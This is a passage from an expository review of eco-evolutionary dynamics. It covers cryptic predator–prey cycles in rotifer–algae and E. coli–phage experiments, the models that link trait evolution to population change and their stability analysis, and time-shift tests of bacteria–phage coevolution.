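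Cryptic cycles also appeared when the prey reproduced sexually and a single gene controlled their defence, but the cycles depended on the prey that inherit one copy of each version of the gene. In the case that cycled strongly, these intermediate prey had half the disadvantage of defence but only 30% of the benefit. When they were better defended than that, the swings in predators and prey types were much smaller.

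### When cryptic cycles occur

The model produces cryptic cycles under three conditions:

- The vulnerable type alone would cycle with the predator.
- The defended type is much harder to eat.
- Defence costs little.

The third condition separates cryptic cycles from the other kinds. When defence has a very large drawback, the defended type cannot establish itself, and the vulnerable type goes through classic cycles with the predator. When the drawback is smaller, the defended type can invade, and the cycles become long and out of phase. The prey total levels off only when the drawback is close to zero.

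If defence carried no fitness penalty (c = 0), the cycle could not last, because the vulnerable type would decline relative to the defended type whenever predators were present and never recover. This complicates one argument that cryptic cycles should be common. Jones and Ellner point to drug-resistant strains of tuberculosis whose resistance carries no measurable penalty, but a cryptic cycle needs a small one.

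The second condition is stricter than it might seem. In *Rapid contemporary evolution and clonal food web dynamics*, Jones, Becks and colleagues (2012) used a similar model and varied the defended clone's food value relative to a value of 1 for the vulnerable clone. At food values up to about 0.1, the populations went through out-of-phase or cryptic cycles, depending on the cost of defence. Around 0.14, both clones and the predator settled to a steady state. At higher values, the defended clone excluded the vulnerable one and either reached a steady state with the predator or, from about 0.3, went through classic cycles with it. These boundaries depend on the other parameters. In Yoshida and colleagues' simulation, where defence cost only 5%, cycling began at about 0.4.

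Oddly, the vulnerable clone survives only when its competitor is nearly inedible. Such a competitor starves the predators, and with few predators around, a clone that puts no resources into defence can persist.

Early experiments with the clumping alga *Chlamydomonas* fit this pattern. In one chemostat, the populations settled to a steady state, with the rotifers holding their numbers at about 100,000 algal cells per millilitre. Another chemostat began with algae from a population that rotifers had grazed for several months. Its populations cycled, and the rotifers were still declining at twice that algal density, which indicates that these algae were better defended. These results, which Jones and colleagues present as preliminary, support only the prediction about when cycling starts, because the cycles were not cryptic.

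### Rotifers that cycled while the algae did not

Yoshida and colleagues turned to the model because two chemostats behaved unexpectedly. Both contained many algal clones, and the group expected both to show the long, out-of-phase cycles seen in its 2003 experiment.

In the first, algal density dropped early and stayed low while rotifer density swung widely. The swings became clearer after the experimenters lowered the dilution rate from 0.98 to 0.80 per day, so this change may have contributed to the pattern.

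The second chemostat ran at a constant 0.84 per day. The experimenters added the rotifers on day 12, and three short cycles with a normal quarter-cycle lag followed. The pattern changed between days 45 and 55, although nobody had altered the conditions. The algae fell to a low, nearly constant density. The rotifers kept cycling, but with smaller swings, and their period rose from about 12 to about 16.5 days.

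One explanation for the switch, based on the model, starts with the days without rotifers, when dense algae competed for scarce nitrogen. That would have let the best competitor take over and left almost no variation, so the algae would at first have behaved like a single clone. A rare defended clone could then have gained a little at each rotifer peak until it was common enough to change the dynamics.

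Nobody measured the algal types in either chemostat, so this is an inference. Yoshida and colleagues checked for contamination, since a second food species could also have sustained the rotifers. They saw no other organisms under the microscope, and the size distribution of the suspended particles had a single peak, at the size of the algae.

The explanation fits the observed period less well than it fits the steady prey total. In Jones and Ellner's simulations, classic cycles last 6 to 12 days and cycles with two prey types last 20 to 40. The observed period of 16.5 days falls between these ranges, although the theory predicts especially long cycles when defence has very little downside for the prey.

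### Bacteria with a marker

Experiments with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and T4, a phage (a virus that attacks bacteria) that kills it, provide the direct evidence that the rotifer runs lack. Bohannan and Lenski (1999) grew the two together in chemostats in *Effect of prey heterogeneity on the response of a model food chain*, and Yoshida and colleagues used results from this work to test their predictions.

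Each of the two main runs began with T4 phage and a susceptible strain of bacteria. After about 75 hours, the experimenters added a resistant strain. It had lost part of the surface molecule that T4 attaches to, which made it completely invulnerable to the phage but a poorer competitor for glucose, the limiting nutrient.

The resistant strain also could not feed on arabinose, a different sugar. This made no difference in the chemostat, but it served as a marker that let the experimenters count the strains separately. Only susceptible bacteria grew on plates with arabinose as the sole source of carbon. To count resistant bacteria, the experimenters first killed the susceptible ones with a concentrated dose of phage.

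Before the resistant strain arrived, the phage and the susceptible bacteria went through one or two cycles. Afterwards, the total density of bacteria became steady to within experimental error, but the phage kept cycling, with its density varying by a factor of about 100,000. The susceptible share of the bacteria rose and fell along with the phage.

One of the two runs provides better evidence for density compensation because it shows it directly. In that run, susceptible bacteria became abundant while phage were scarce, and the resistant strain declined by nearly the same amount, so the total hardly changed.

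In the other run, the susceptible strain was too rare for the same test. If one bacterium in a thousand is susceptible, doubling that strain raises the total by only 0.1%, far less than the counting error. The resistant strain may have fallen by the same amount, but the counts are not precise enough to show it. Several further runs had the same problem.

The total prey population can therefore look flat for two reasons. Two abundant types may offset each other, or most of the prey may have stopped interacting with the predator while a small vulnerable remainder keeps the predator's cycle going. The second reason fits Bohannan and Lenski's earlier conclusion that invulnerable prey shift control of the food chain away from the consumer and towards the supply of nutrients.

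In two other chemostats, resistant bacteria arose by mutation. They appeared later in the run than the marked strain had been added in the other experiments, which left a longer record of ordinary cycles for comparison. These runs show the change most clearly. Once resistant bacteria were abundant, the total bacterial population steadied and the phage cycles became markedly longer. But the mutants had no marker, so the experimenters could not track the two types separately after the resistant one became dominant.

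### Measuring an interaction that the totals hide

Ecologists often use counts over time to estimate how strongly two species interact. They look for a relationship between the abundance of one species and the growth rate of the other. Researchers have used such methods on tide-pool fish, lake plankton, and the wolves and moose of Isle Royale, among others.

In a cryptic cycle that relationship almost disappears. When rotifer density is plotted against algal density for the second chemostat after day 55, the points form a narrow vertical band, because rotifer density varies widely while algal density barely changes. An ecologist who did not know what rotifers eat would conclude that the two species hardly interacted. Robinson (2007) explains in *In “Cryptic” Population Dynamics, Absence of Evidence Is Not Evidence of Absence* that ecologists had generally drawn that conclusion when a predator's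 numbers fluctuated and its supposed prey's did not.

A flat prey total is therefore not evidence of a weak interaction. When a cycle is only partly hidden, the totals show some relationship but not its true strength. Researchers can see the link if they can tell the types apart. In the marked bacteria, for example, phage density tracks the susceptible share of the population, even though it has no visible relationship with the total.

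A similar effect occurs among species. Yoshida and colleagues cite a study of lake plankton in which more grazing changed which species of algae were common but left the total amount of algae about the same. Plankton ecologists can detect this because they routinely identify species. Clones of a single species usually look alike, so the replacement of one clone by another is much easier to miss.

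Experiments that change the number of predators may avoid this problem, depending on the design. Yoshida and colleagues simulated both press experiments, in which researchers move predator density to a new level and hold it there, and pulse experiments, in which they change it once and then leave the populations alone.

A press experiment, which holds predators at a changed density, can greatly exaggerate the interaction. The two prey types are in balance only at the predator density P*. If researchers hold predators slightly above P*, the defended type keeps gaining until it has excluded the vulnerable one. If they hold predators slightly below P*, the vulnerable type excludes the defended one. The prey total can then change far more than it would with a single type of prey. The long-run result depends on whether predator density was raised or lowered, and the size of the change affects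 only how quickly one type takes over.

The mistake is holding the predators constant, which removes the feedback. Normally, the spread of defended prey would reduce predator numbers, and the vulnerable type would then recover.

A pulse leaves the feedback loop intact, so if predators and prey have similar generation times, predator numbers soon return towards their old level and the prey mix swings back with them. Yoshida and colleagues searched two models for cases in which prey evolution badly distorted the first response to a pulse, such as the lowest prey density after adding predators. They found none where it changed that response by much more than a factor of two. Later stages can still differ, since the populations may oscillate instead of returning smoothly.

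This advantage disappears when predators live much longer than their prey, because predator numbers then stay changed for many prey generations and a pulse acts like a press. The comparison also comes entirely from simulations, and a factor of two is a large error if the aim is to rank interactions by strength.

### How widely the idea has been confirmed

Yoshida and colleagues argued that cryptic cycles could be common, because about 30% of the available long-term population records show cycles, nearly all natural populations vary genetically, and many studies of defence have found little or no cost. The last point is the least secure. A study may fail to find a cost because the cost is small, but also because the study was too small or measured the wrong trait.

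More recent work has not added many observed cases. *Quantifying the capacity for contemporary trait changes to drive intermittent predator–prey cycles* (van Velzen, Gaedke and Klauschies, 2022) and *Roadmap on biology in time varying environments* both still use the 2007 results as their example of cryptic cycles driven by evolution. The *Roadmap* also points out that new mutants start in very small numbers, so models should track individuals and not only smooth densities. The same concern applies to the predators, because their equilibrium number in the model approaches zero as defence becomes less of a burden on the prey. In a real vessel, a run of chance deaths could wipe them out before their numbers began to rise again.

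The reanalysis of old time series by Hiltunen and colleagues does not fill the gap, because they looked for longer, out-of-phase cycles, not for prey totals that stayed level.

Cryptic cycles can have other causes. Van Velzen and colleagues describe an experiment with the water flea *Daphnia* and algae in which the predator's cycles seemed disconnected from the prey. This happened because juvenile and adult *Daphnia* affect the population differently, not because the algae evolved. If predator numbers cycle while the prey total stays level, that is a reason to look for changing prey types, but it doesn't prove that they are the cause.

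The evidence from outside the laboratory is even thinner. De Meester and colleagues noted that most experiments on eco-evolutionary dynamics were proofs of principle in highly simplified settings. They knew of no study of larger organisms that had followed evolution and its ecological effects in several interacting species at once. A 2023 field study by Zamorano and co-workers reported a complete feedback loop in the wild, but not a hidden population cycle. In that loop, the evolution of a stick insect's camouflage alters how heavily birds prey on the insects.

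Biologists have extended the word "cryptic" to any case in which ecological and evolutionary changes combine into something that looks simpler, such as stability or no response at all. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night* suggests that this could explain why researchers have found so little evidence that animals and plants evolve in response to street lighting. Populations in lit and dark places might differ genetically but look the same in the field because their surroundings directly affect their traits in the opposite direction. This is plausible but untested, and populations that had not evolved would also look the same. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to separate the genetic and environmental effects on these traits, for example by raising both populations under the same light.

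## Models in which traits and population sizes change together

Theorists mostly use three approaches to model a trait and population sizes changing together. Adaptive dynamics follows a resident type and the mutants that replace it, quantitative genetics follows the average of a continuously varying trait, and clonal models, such as the many-clone model of the rotifer chemostat, follow every type separately. With one population and one trait, each can take the general form given earlier, in which population size N changes at rate F(N, z) and the trait z at rate εG(N, z), where ε is the speed ratio. The three approaches separate the timescales differently because they make different assumptions about heritable variation.

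### Adaptive dynamics and the canonical equation

Adaptive dynamics treats evolution as a series of replacements. A population of one type settles, a slightly different mutant appears, and the mutant either dies out or takes over. Dieckmann (1997), in *The Dynamical Theory of Coevolution*, reprints the 1996 paper in which he and Richard Law derived the average speed of this process from the births, deaths and mutations of individuals. For one species with resident trait z, their canonical equation is

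dz/dt = ½ μVN̂(z) × ∂s(y | z)/∂y, at y = z

Here μ is the probability that a newborn is a mutant, V is the variance of the mutational steps, N̂(z) is the settled population size, and s(y | z) is the invasion fitness of a mutant y.

If each individual gives birth at rate b, the population produces μbN̂ mutants per unit of time. Each mutant lineage starts with one individual, so even an advantageous one may die out by chance. A lineage escapes extinction with probability s/b if its advantage s is positive, and otherwise always dies out. If b is 0.5 per day and s is 0.01 per day, 98% of mutant lineages die out.

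Multiplying the two rates gives μN̂s successful mutants per unit time, with b cancelling because a mutant's birth rate is almost the same as the resident's. For a small mutational step k, s is about k times the slope ∂s/∂y. Mutants with that step therefore move the trait at an average rate of μN̂k² times the slope. The average of k² is V, but half of all mutations go in the unfavourable direction and never spread, which accounts for the ½.

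The timescales are separate only if mutations are rare, and this assumption is easy to violate. A population of a million individuals with a birth rate of 0.5 per day and a mutation probability of one in a million produces a mutant every two days. If every mutant had an advantage of 0.01 per day, one would establish itself about every 100 days but would need roughly 1,000 days to reach half the population. Several mutants would therefore be spreading at once, whereas the canonical equation assumes that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next arises.

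If mutations are common, a modeller can simulate the individuals in a population of many types, with each birth, death and mutation happening at random. Dieckmann's derivation starts from this kind of model. If mutations are assumed to be rare, the model becomes a random walk from one resident type to the next, and if they are also assumed to be small, the average of that walk follows the canonical equation.

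Dieckmann warns that the equation applies only under restrictive conditions. For example, it misses a slowdown in evolution near an equilibrium. When the resident is already close to the best trait value, most mutations in the right direction overshoot it. Those that overshoot far enough do worse than the resident, so fewer mutants succeed than the equation predicts.

The canonical equation does add something that the test for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) lacks: it shows whether evolution leads to the ESS at all. Suppose that invasion fitness is

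s(y | z) = −½(y² − z²) + 2z(y − z)

If the resident is at z = 0, every mutant has negative fitness, −½y², so zero is an ESS. But the slope of mutant fitness at y = z equals z, so a population that starts at 0.1 evolves towards higher values, and one that starts at −0.1 evolves towards lower ones. Theorists call such an unreachable ESS a "Garden of Eden". Conversely, in evolutionary branching, a population evolves towards a trait value that mutants on both sides can then invade, and it splits into two diverging types.

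When two species evolve, their traits may never settle. Dieckmann applies the theory to a predator and its prey whose body sizes both evolve, with the predator best at catching prey of about its own size. Depending on the parameters, the two sizes settle, the predator dies out, or the sizes cycle permanently. Two slowly evolving traits can cycle in this way even though the populations stay at equilibrium throughout, whereas a single slowly evolving trait cannot.

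### Quantitative genetics and the average trait

Many populations contain plenty of heritable variation before any new mutation arrives. Quantitative genetics starts from that variation. In 1976 Russell Lande showed that if a trait keeps a normal distribution with constant variance, its average changes according to

dz/dt = h²σ² ∂W/∂z

Here z is the average trait, σ² is the variance of the trait among individuals, and W is the population's average fitness. The heritability h² is the fraction of σ² that is genetic.

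Schreiber and Patel (2015), in *Evolutionarily induced alternative states and coexistence in systems with apparent competition*, combine Lande's equation with a model of one predator and two prey species:

dNᵢ/dt = rᵢNᵢ(1 − Nᵢ/Kᵢ) − Aᵢ(z)NᵢP  (prey 1 and prey 2)

dP/dt = WP, where W = e₁A₁(z)N₁ + e₂A₂(z)N₂ − m  (predator)

dz/dt = h²σ² ∂W/∂z  (the predator's average trait)

Prey species i has density Nᵢ, maximum growth rate rᵢ and carrying capacity Kᵢ, the density at which it stops growing when there are no predators. The predator has density P and death rate m, and it turns prey i into offspring with efficiency eᵢ. Its average attack rate on prey i is

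Aᵢ(z) = [αᵢτᵢ/√(σ² + τᵢ²)] × exp[−(z − θᵢ)²/(2(σ² + τᵢ²))]

where θᵢ is the best trait value for catching prey i, αᵢ is the attack rate of a predator with exactly that value, and τᵢ sets how much a predator can differ from θᵢ before its attack rate drops sharply.

Differences among individual predators directly affect the average attack rate. With σ at 0.3 and τ at 0.4, a predator population whose average trait is optimal for attacking a prey species attacks it at 80% of the best possible rate, because many individuals differ from the optimum. If the average is one unit away from the optimum, the population attacks at about 11% of the best rate, whereas a population of identical predators at the same distance would attack at about 4%.

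Trait differences among individuals affect the ecology whether or not they are heritable, so raising the genetic variance alone would change the ecology as well as the speed of evolution. Schreiber and Patel avoid this problem by holding the total trait variance, σ², constant and varying the heritability, h². Heritability then sets the speed of evolution relative to ecology, and at h² = 0 the model becomes an ordinary predator–prey model with a fixed trait.

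Low heritability makes evolution much slower than population change in this model. For any fixed trait value, the three populations converge to a single equilibrium, and they move through these equilibria as the predator's trait slowly evolves. The outcome depends on how far apart the predator's optimal trait values for catching the two prey are. If they are close together, the predator can drive the more vulnerable prey extinct. At intermediate distances, all three species persist from any starting point. If the optima are very far apart, a predator halfway between them catches neither prey well and may die out, even though one that started near one of the optima could have survived.

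The equation does not change when heritability is high, but its accuracy then depends on assuming that the trait stays normally distributed with constant variance, which is harder to defend when selection quickly uses up variation. Schreiber and Patel expect the constant-variance assumption to fail over long periods, but they cite simulations in which the normal approximation remained remarkably accurate under a wide range of conditions. Peter Abrams and Hiroyuki Matsuda studied the case in which ecological and evolutionary timescales are not separated in a 1997 paper on how prey adaptation can cause predator–prey cycles.

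### Clonal models

A clonal model gives each type its own growth equation. As Cortez, Patel and Schreiber (2020), in *Destabilizing evolutionary and eco-evolutionary feedbacks drive empirical eco-evolutionary cycles*, point out, a model with two clones can be rewritten in terms of their total density and the share of one of them. If the clones have densities C₁ and C₂ and per-capita growth rates w₁ and w₂, then N = C₁ + C₂, x = C₁/N, and

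dN/dt = N[xw₁ + (1 − x)w₂]

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(w₁ − w₂)

The second equation has the same form as Lande's. If we score the first clone as 1 and the second as 0, then x(1 − x) is the variance of the score, and w₁ − w₂ is the slope of fitness against it. But this variance changes as one clone replaces the other. It is 0.25 when the clones are equally common and about 0.01 when one of them makes up 1% of the population. The same difference in growth rate therefore changes the clones' shares about 25 times more slowly when one clone is that rare than when they are equally common.

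Ecological and evolutionary timescales are separate when the clones grow at nearly the same rate or when one clone is very rare. If neither is true, the modeller can still use the equations unchanged because they track every clone. The main limitation is that the modeller has to choose the clones in advance, and no new ones appear unless the model includes mutation.

It is also harder to change the speed of evolution on its own. Cortez and colleagues do it by multiplying the equation for x by a constant, but in a real culture w₁ and w₂ determine both equations, so changing the clones' growth rates would usually change the ecology too.

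### Fast–slow analysis

Fast–slow analysis, also called singular perturbation theory, studies a model by letting its fast part settle and then following the slow part.

If ecology is much faster than evolution, the usual separation of timescales applies, and population size tracks its equilibrium as the trait evolves. This holds only while the equilibrium is stable. If gradual evolution carries the trait to a point where the equilibrium disappears, the population can suddenly crash or jump to another level.

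Alexander Khibnik and Alexey Kondrashov used this approach in 1997 to study the coevolution of predators and prey. They distinguished endless evolutionary cycles driven by ecology, by genetics, and by their interaction. Jones and Ellner note that the canonical equation makes a stronger assumption than this analysis, which lets traits change continuously but slowly.

If evolution is fast, the modeller holds the population sizes constant and solves G(N, z) = 0 for the trait. Michael Cortez and Stephen Ellner developed this approach for predator–prey systems in 2010. *Rapid clonal evolution and food web dynamics*, a conference abstract on aquatic microcosms, describes how the fast–slow method reduces a model with many clones to two variables, the abundances of predator and prey.

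For example, when prey are either vulnerable or defended, the populations follow one predator–prey model while almost all prey are vulnerable and another while almost all are defended. They switch models after selection reverses.

The switch takes time. If a clone has fallen to one in a million and then gains an advantage of 0.2 per day, it needs about 69 days to reach half the population. Faster selection does not remove this delay, because it also makes the losing clone rarer before conditions turn in its favour. In *Comparing the Eco-Coevolutionary Dynamics and the Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of Predator-Prey Systems*, Cortez, Weitz and Ellner apply the same method to systems in which both species evolve.

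At intermediate speeds, neither process settles first. The equilibria stay in the same place, because εG is zero exactly when G is zero, but their stability can change.

### How the speed of evolution changes stability

To test an equilibrium, suppose that a small disturbance moves the population by n and the trait by q. Close to the equilibrium, the model becomes

dn/dt = F_N n + F_z q

dq/dt = ε(G_N n + G_z q)

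The coefficients are the slopes of F and G at the equilibrium. F_N, for example, measures how population size affects its own growth, and G_N measures how it affects the evolution of the trait. With the population first and the trait second, they form the matrix

[[F_N, F_z], [εG_N, εG_z]]

The Jacobian matrix has trace T = F_N + εG_z and determinant D = ε(F_N G_z − F_z G_N). A small disturbance dies away if T is negative and D is positive, and it oscillates as it grows or shrinks if T² is less than 4D. Changing ε cannot change the sign of D, so with one population and one trait, the speed of evolution affects stability only through the trace.

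The matrix [[−1, 1], [−ε, 0.5ε]] has determinant (−1)(0.5ε) − (1)(−ε) = 0.5ε, which is positive for any positive ε. Its trace is −1 + 0.5ε, so the equilibrium is stable when ε is below 2 and unstable when it is above 2. At ε = 1, oscillations around the equilibrium shrink by a factor of about 11 in each cycle. At ε = 4, they grow by the same factor. Above about 11.7, a disturbance grows without oscillating.

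In this example, the population returns to equilibrium if the trait is held fixed, but the trait moves away from equilibrium if the population is held fixed. A higher trait value increases the population, and a larger population selects for a lower trait value. This feedback brings the trait back to equilibrium if evolution is slow, but if evolution is fast, the trait moves too far before the population responds.

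When a predator is midway between specialising on one prey species and specialising on another, becoming slightly better at catching prey 1 may favour further improvement. But as prey 1 becomes scarcer and prey 2 more common, selection favours moving back. In Schreiber and Patel's terms, low heritability leaves time for prey numbers to change enough to cause this reversal.

Faster evolution has the opposite effect in the matrix [[1, 2], [−ε, −ε]]. The determinant is (1)(−ε) − (2)(−ε) = ε, which is positive, and the trace is 1 − ε. The equilibrium is therefore unstable when ε is below 1 and stable when it is above 1.

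In this case, the population moves away from its equilibrium if the trait is fixed. This can happen to prey when there is a limit to how much predators can eat, because each prey animal is safer in a larger population. The trait stabilizes itself, however, and when the population is too large, it evolves in the direction that slows population growth. This stabilizes the population only if evolution is fast enough. The usual assumption for slow evolution, that the population settles before the trait changes, does not hold here because the population would not settle at this equilibrium with the trait fixed.

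When evolution is very slow, the equilibrium is stable if F_N and G_z − F_z G_N/F_N are both negative. The second expression is the trait's effect on its own evolution after the population has adjusted. When evolution is very fast, the equilibrium is stable if G_z and F_N − F_z G_N/G_z are both negative. The first example meets the conditions for slow evolution, with values of −1 and −0.5, and the second meets those for fast evolution, with values of −1 and −1.

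Patel, Cortez and Schreiber (2018), in *Partitioning the Effects of Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks on Community Stability*, extend this reasoning to any number of species and traits when evolution is either slow or fast. In their models of competing species and food chains, whether the feedback stabilises the community depends on the shape of the trade-offs, the genetic correlations between traits and the speed of evolution.

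### Stability in models fitted to real systems

Cortez and colleagues applied the same idea to nine published models with parameters estimated from real predators and prey or hosts and parasites. They first tested whether the populations were stable with all traits held at equilibrium, then whether the traits were stable with all populations held at equilibrium. They also varied the speed of evolution in each complete model.

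| Populations alone | Traits alone | Number of models | Effect of the speed of evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Unstable | 4 | Steady when evolution is slow, cycling when it is fast |
| Unstable | Unstable | 1 | Cycling at every speed |
| Stable | Stable | 3 | Steady at every speed |
| Stable | Stable | 1 | Cycling only at intermediate speeds |
| Unstable | Stable | 0 | No examples |

Four of the nine models behave like the first matrix, including models of the rotifer–algae experiments. None has the combination in the second matrix, where evolution stabilises populations that would otherwise be unstable. This is some evidence that faster evolution destabilises exploiter–victim systems more often than it stabilises them. But nine is a small sample, and researchers may be more likely to build such models for systems that cycle.

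The model that cycles only at intermediate speeds describes hosts evolving resistance to a parasite. Its populations and traits are each stable on their own, and the complete model is stable when evolution is very slow or very fast. Analyzing only those two extremes would miss the cycles. A model with one population and one trait cannot cycle this way, because its trace would be negative at every speed. With more variables, the trace and determinant are not enough to establish stability. Cortez and colleagues say there is still no general theory of when intermediate speeds cause cycles.

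At the speeds estimated for the real systems, however, the separate tests of ecology and evolution worked for eight of the nine models. They correctly predicted whether the whole system would cycle, assuming that it cycles whenever either part is unstable. The exception was Kasada's rotifer model, in which the interaction between ecology and evolution stabilised an unstable trait.

Researchers could test some of these predictions by starting cultures with the same average trait but different amounts of genetic variation. Less variation slows evolution without changing the initial average trait. Removing the predator would not be a fair test, because the theory describes holding a variable at its equilibrium value, not reducing it to zero. *Genetic variation determines which feedbacks drive and alter predator–prey eco-evolutionary cycles* (Cortez 2018) uses a model in which both species evolve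 to show that the amount of variation in each also affects the phase lag between predator and prey.

Results from small communities may not hold for large ones. *Destabilizing effects of eco-evolutionary feedback on community stability* reports simulations of many plant and herbivore species in which eco-evolutionary feedback made communities less stable, although work on simpler communities had suggested it could stabilise them.

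### Recent models of cycles, chaos and branching

In two models published in 2026, traits and population sizes can change in more complicated ways than a stability test suggests, either as they approach an equilibrium or when there is none.

*Eco-evolutionary cycles in a matching type predator-prey interaction* (Costa, Czuppon and Forien, 2026) models two types of predator, each of which eats only the matching type of prey. Births, deaths and mutations occur at random. When one prey type is common, its matching predator spreads. This gives the other prey type an advantage, and once that prey has taken over, its own predator spreads.

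In models where traits and population sizes change together, both often cycle forever. Costa and colleagues include competition within each species and find that the cycles eventually end. When all four types can coexist, each invasion leaves the losing types less rare than the previous invasion did, so they recover sooner and the cycles get shorter.

Each pair of invasions can take much less time than the previous pair. Suppose that prey without predators would settle at a density of 1, predators living on other food would settle at 0.5, and predation and competition have equally strong effects within each species. By Costa and colleagues' formula, each pair then takes at most a sixth as long as the one before. If the first pair takes 60 days, all later pairs together take at most 12.

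At first, the populations in the model have time to settle between invasions, but eventually the invasions come too quickly and the timescales are no longer clearly separated. Costa and colleagues prove that all four types then approach a steady state, although they had to change the competition terms slightly to prove this. With other parameter values, the repeated invasions end with all the predators or all the prey extinct.

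Heyde and Mahadevan (2026), in *Self-propelled evolution on regenerating landscapes*, model a population that uses up whatever makes its current traits successful. For each possible trait value, let n be the share of the population with that trait and u its fitness, which depends on a resource that can recover. Then

dn/dt = n(u − φ)

du/dt = −ηu(n − φ)

Here φ is the population's average fitness, and η is the speed of the environment relative to the population. (Heyde and Mahadevan write ε for η, but a high value in their model means a fast environment, not fast evolution.)

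If η is zero, the environment never changes and average fitness never falls. If η is positive, types that become common change the environment in ways that remove their advantage. This produces regular oscillations with two types and can produce chaos with three. When the environment changes very slowly, one type dominates for long periods before another abruptly replaces it. When it changes very quickly, the favoured type keeps switching and the population shifts slowly towards whichever type is currently favoured.

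With a continuous trait, evolution can begin even when every trait value is equally good. The population depletes the resource at its current trait value, which makes the values on either side more favourable. It then splits into two groups that move apart and can split again. The variance of each group changes as this happens, so Lande's assumption of constant variance does not hold.

Heyde and Mahadevan's model includes less of the ecology, because it keeps the total population and the total resource constant and follows only how they are distributed among traits. It therefore shows that feedback between traits and their environment is enough to produce oscillation, chaos and branching, but not how population booms and crashes would affect these dynamics.

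### When separating the timescales is good enough

Separating the timescales makes models easier to solve and often gives the right answer. It also correctly locates any equilibrium of the equations for F and G, so a modeller who wants to know only where a population could reach equilibrium may not need to know how fast it evolves.

No single value of ε is small enough to make the method safe in every case. In the first matrix example, the slow-evolution analysis correctly predicts stability until evolution is twice as fast as ecology, but it gets the path back to equilibrium wrong at much smaller values of ε. At ε = 0.25, it predicts that a disturbance eventually shrinks at a rate of 0.125 per unit of time, compared with 0.18 in the full model. From about ε = 0.34, the full model oscillates around equilibrium as it returns, which the simplified model can never do. The average ratio of about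 a quarter that DeLong and colleagues measured is not exactly ε, but it suggests that such errors are likely to be common in real populations.

Errors in the path matter if a population could die out before it recovers, or if the path is very long. *Instant cost and delayed reward* (Argasinski, Rudnicki and Szczelina, 2026) describes "ghost attractors", states in which a population appears settled for a long time before moving rapidly to its true equilibrium. These can occur when parameter values are close to those that would produce an equilibrium there. An ecologist observing the population during this period could easily mistake it for a stable one.

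The model also includes the time that young animals take to mature. The number of new adults therefore depends on how many adults there were in the past. If the population has doubled since then, there are half as many new adults per existing adult as in a constant population. A long enough delay can make an equilibrium unstable without moving it.

The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics uses only the slope of fitness next to the resident, so it cannot predict when a large mutation will carry a mutant across a fitness valley. Dieckmann's corrections for larger mutations can also shift the lines along which a species' trait stops changing, so the canonical equation may misplace an equilibrium when mutations are large. With standing variation, selection can start as soon as conditions change, without a new mutation. A clonal or quantitative-genetic model is therefore usually a better starting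 point than adaptive dynamics for a population that already contains many types.

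## When both sides evolve: bacteria and their viruses

In most of the experiments described so far, only the prey evolved. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, can evolve as fast as their hosts. The two can therefore coevolve, meaning each keeps evolving in response to the other. The eco-evolutionary feedback then involves two evolving traits, the host's resistance and the virus's infectivity.

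A phage attaches to a molecule on a bacterium's surface, injects its DNA and makes the cell produce new phages until it bursts. A mutant bacterium with an altered molecule can survive, and a mutant phage that attaches to the altered molecule can then infect hosts that other phages cannot. Such mutants appear often because the populations are huge and generations are short. If a flask holds a billion bacteria and one division in 100 million produces a resistant cell, about ten new resistant cells appear in every generation.

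Population size and density affect how fast both sides evolve. As *Ecological and Evolutionary Processes Shaping Viral Genetic Diversity* explains, hosts and viruses meet more often in dense populations, so selection is stronger there. Large populations also produce more mutations and lose fewer useful ones by chance. If the resulting changes in resistance or infectivity alter population sizes, they complete the feedback loop.

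Bacteria and phages also survive freezing, so a researcher can thaw bacteria from day 10 of an experiment and expose them to phages from day 50, which they could not have encountered in the original flask.

### The time-shift test

Biologists call this kind of comparison a time-shift test. In a typical version, the researchers:

1. Take samples from the culture at regular intervals and freeze them.
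2. Separate the bacteria from the phages in each sample, and grow individual bacterial clones.
3. Expose clones from each date to phages from every date.
4. Record which clones the phages can kill.
5. Compare how well each date's bacteria resist phages from their past, present and future.

If infections become rarer during an experiment, the bacteria may have become more resistant or the phages less infective. A time-shift test can distinguish these explanations by keeping one side the same. If phages from a single date infect fewer and fewer of the bacteria from successive dates, the bacteria must have changed. If phages from successive dates infect more and more of the bacteria from a single date, the phages must have changed.

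The test can also distinguish two kinds of coevolution. In an arms race, resistance and infectivity both broaden. New bacteria resist the old phages and some newer ones, and new phages can infect old and new hosts. In fluctuating selection, types replace one another without their resistance or infectivity broadening. When one type of bacterium becomes common, the phages that infect it spread and make it rarer, and another type takes its place.

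Rarity can help predators as well as prey. In the model by Costa and colleagues, a rare predator type benefits indirectly because the common predator limits the other prey, which leaves more room for the rare predator's prey to grow.

Suppose researchers test bacteria from day 40 of an experiment. The two kinds of coevolution might give results like these:

| Share of day-40 bacteria that resist | Phages from day 20 | Phages from day 40 | Phages from day 60 |
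|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Fluctuating selection | 30% | 60% | 30% |

In the arms race, the bacteria still resist the old phages but have not yet been exposed to the future ones. Under fluctuating selection, they have lost much of their resistance to the old phages. The highest figure does not have to fall on day 40, because its timing depends on how quickly each side responds to the other.

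If the same types return every 20 days, populations sampled 20 days apart will appear unchanged. Researchers therefore also look at how many of the phage samples each clone resists. That number rises in an arms race and stays about the same under fluctuating selection. They need to test clones one at a time, because an average resistance of 50% could mean that every clone resists half the phages or that half the clones resist them all.

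### Experiments that followed part of the loop

Bohannan and Lenski's experiments with *E. coli* and phage T4, including the runs in which the total number of bacteria stayed flat, show how resource supply and resistance affect each other. In a 1997 experiment, they compared chemostats that received 0.1 or 0.5 milligrams of glucose per litre. The richer supply greatly increased the number of phages, only slightly increased the number of bacteria, and made both populations fluctuate more.

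The Lotka–Volterra model gives a similar result, because the number of prey needed to keep the predator population steady does not depend on how fast the prey can grow. Extra food for the prey therefore ends up supporting more predators.

Resistance changes this. While phages keep susceptible bacteria scarce, much of the glucose goes unused, and a resistant mutant can grow on it. A richer supply leaves more glucose unused, which gives the mutant a bigger advantage. Once resistant bacteria are common, adding glucose produces more bacteria.

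These experiments connect evolution to population size. The bacteria evolved resistance to T4, but T4 did not evolve a way to infect the resistant bacteria.

In 2002, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey studied evolution in both the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage that infects it. They grew the two together in replicate tubes for roughly 400 bacterial generations, repeatedly moving a small part of each culture into fresh medium. All the tubes started with genetically identical bacteria and phages.

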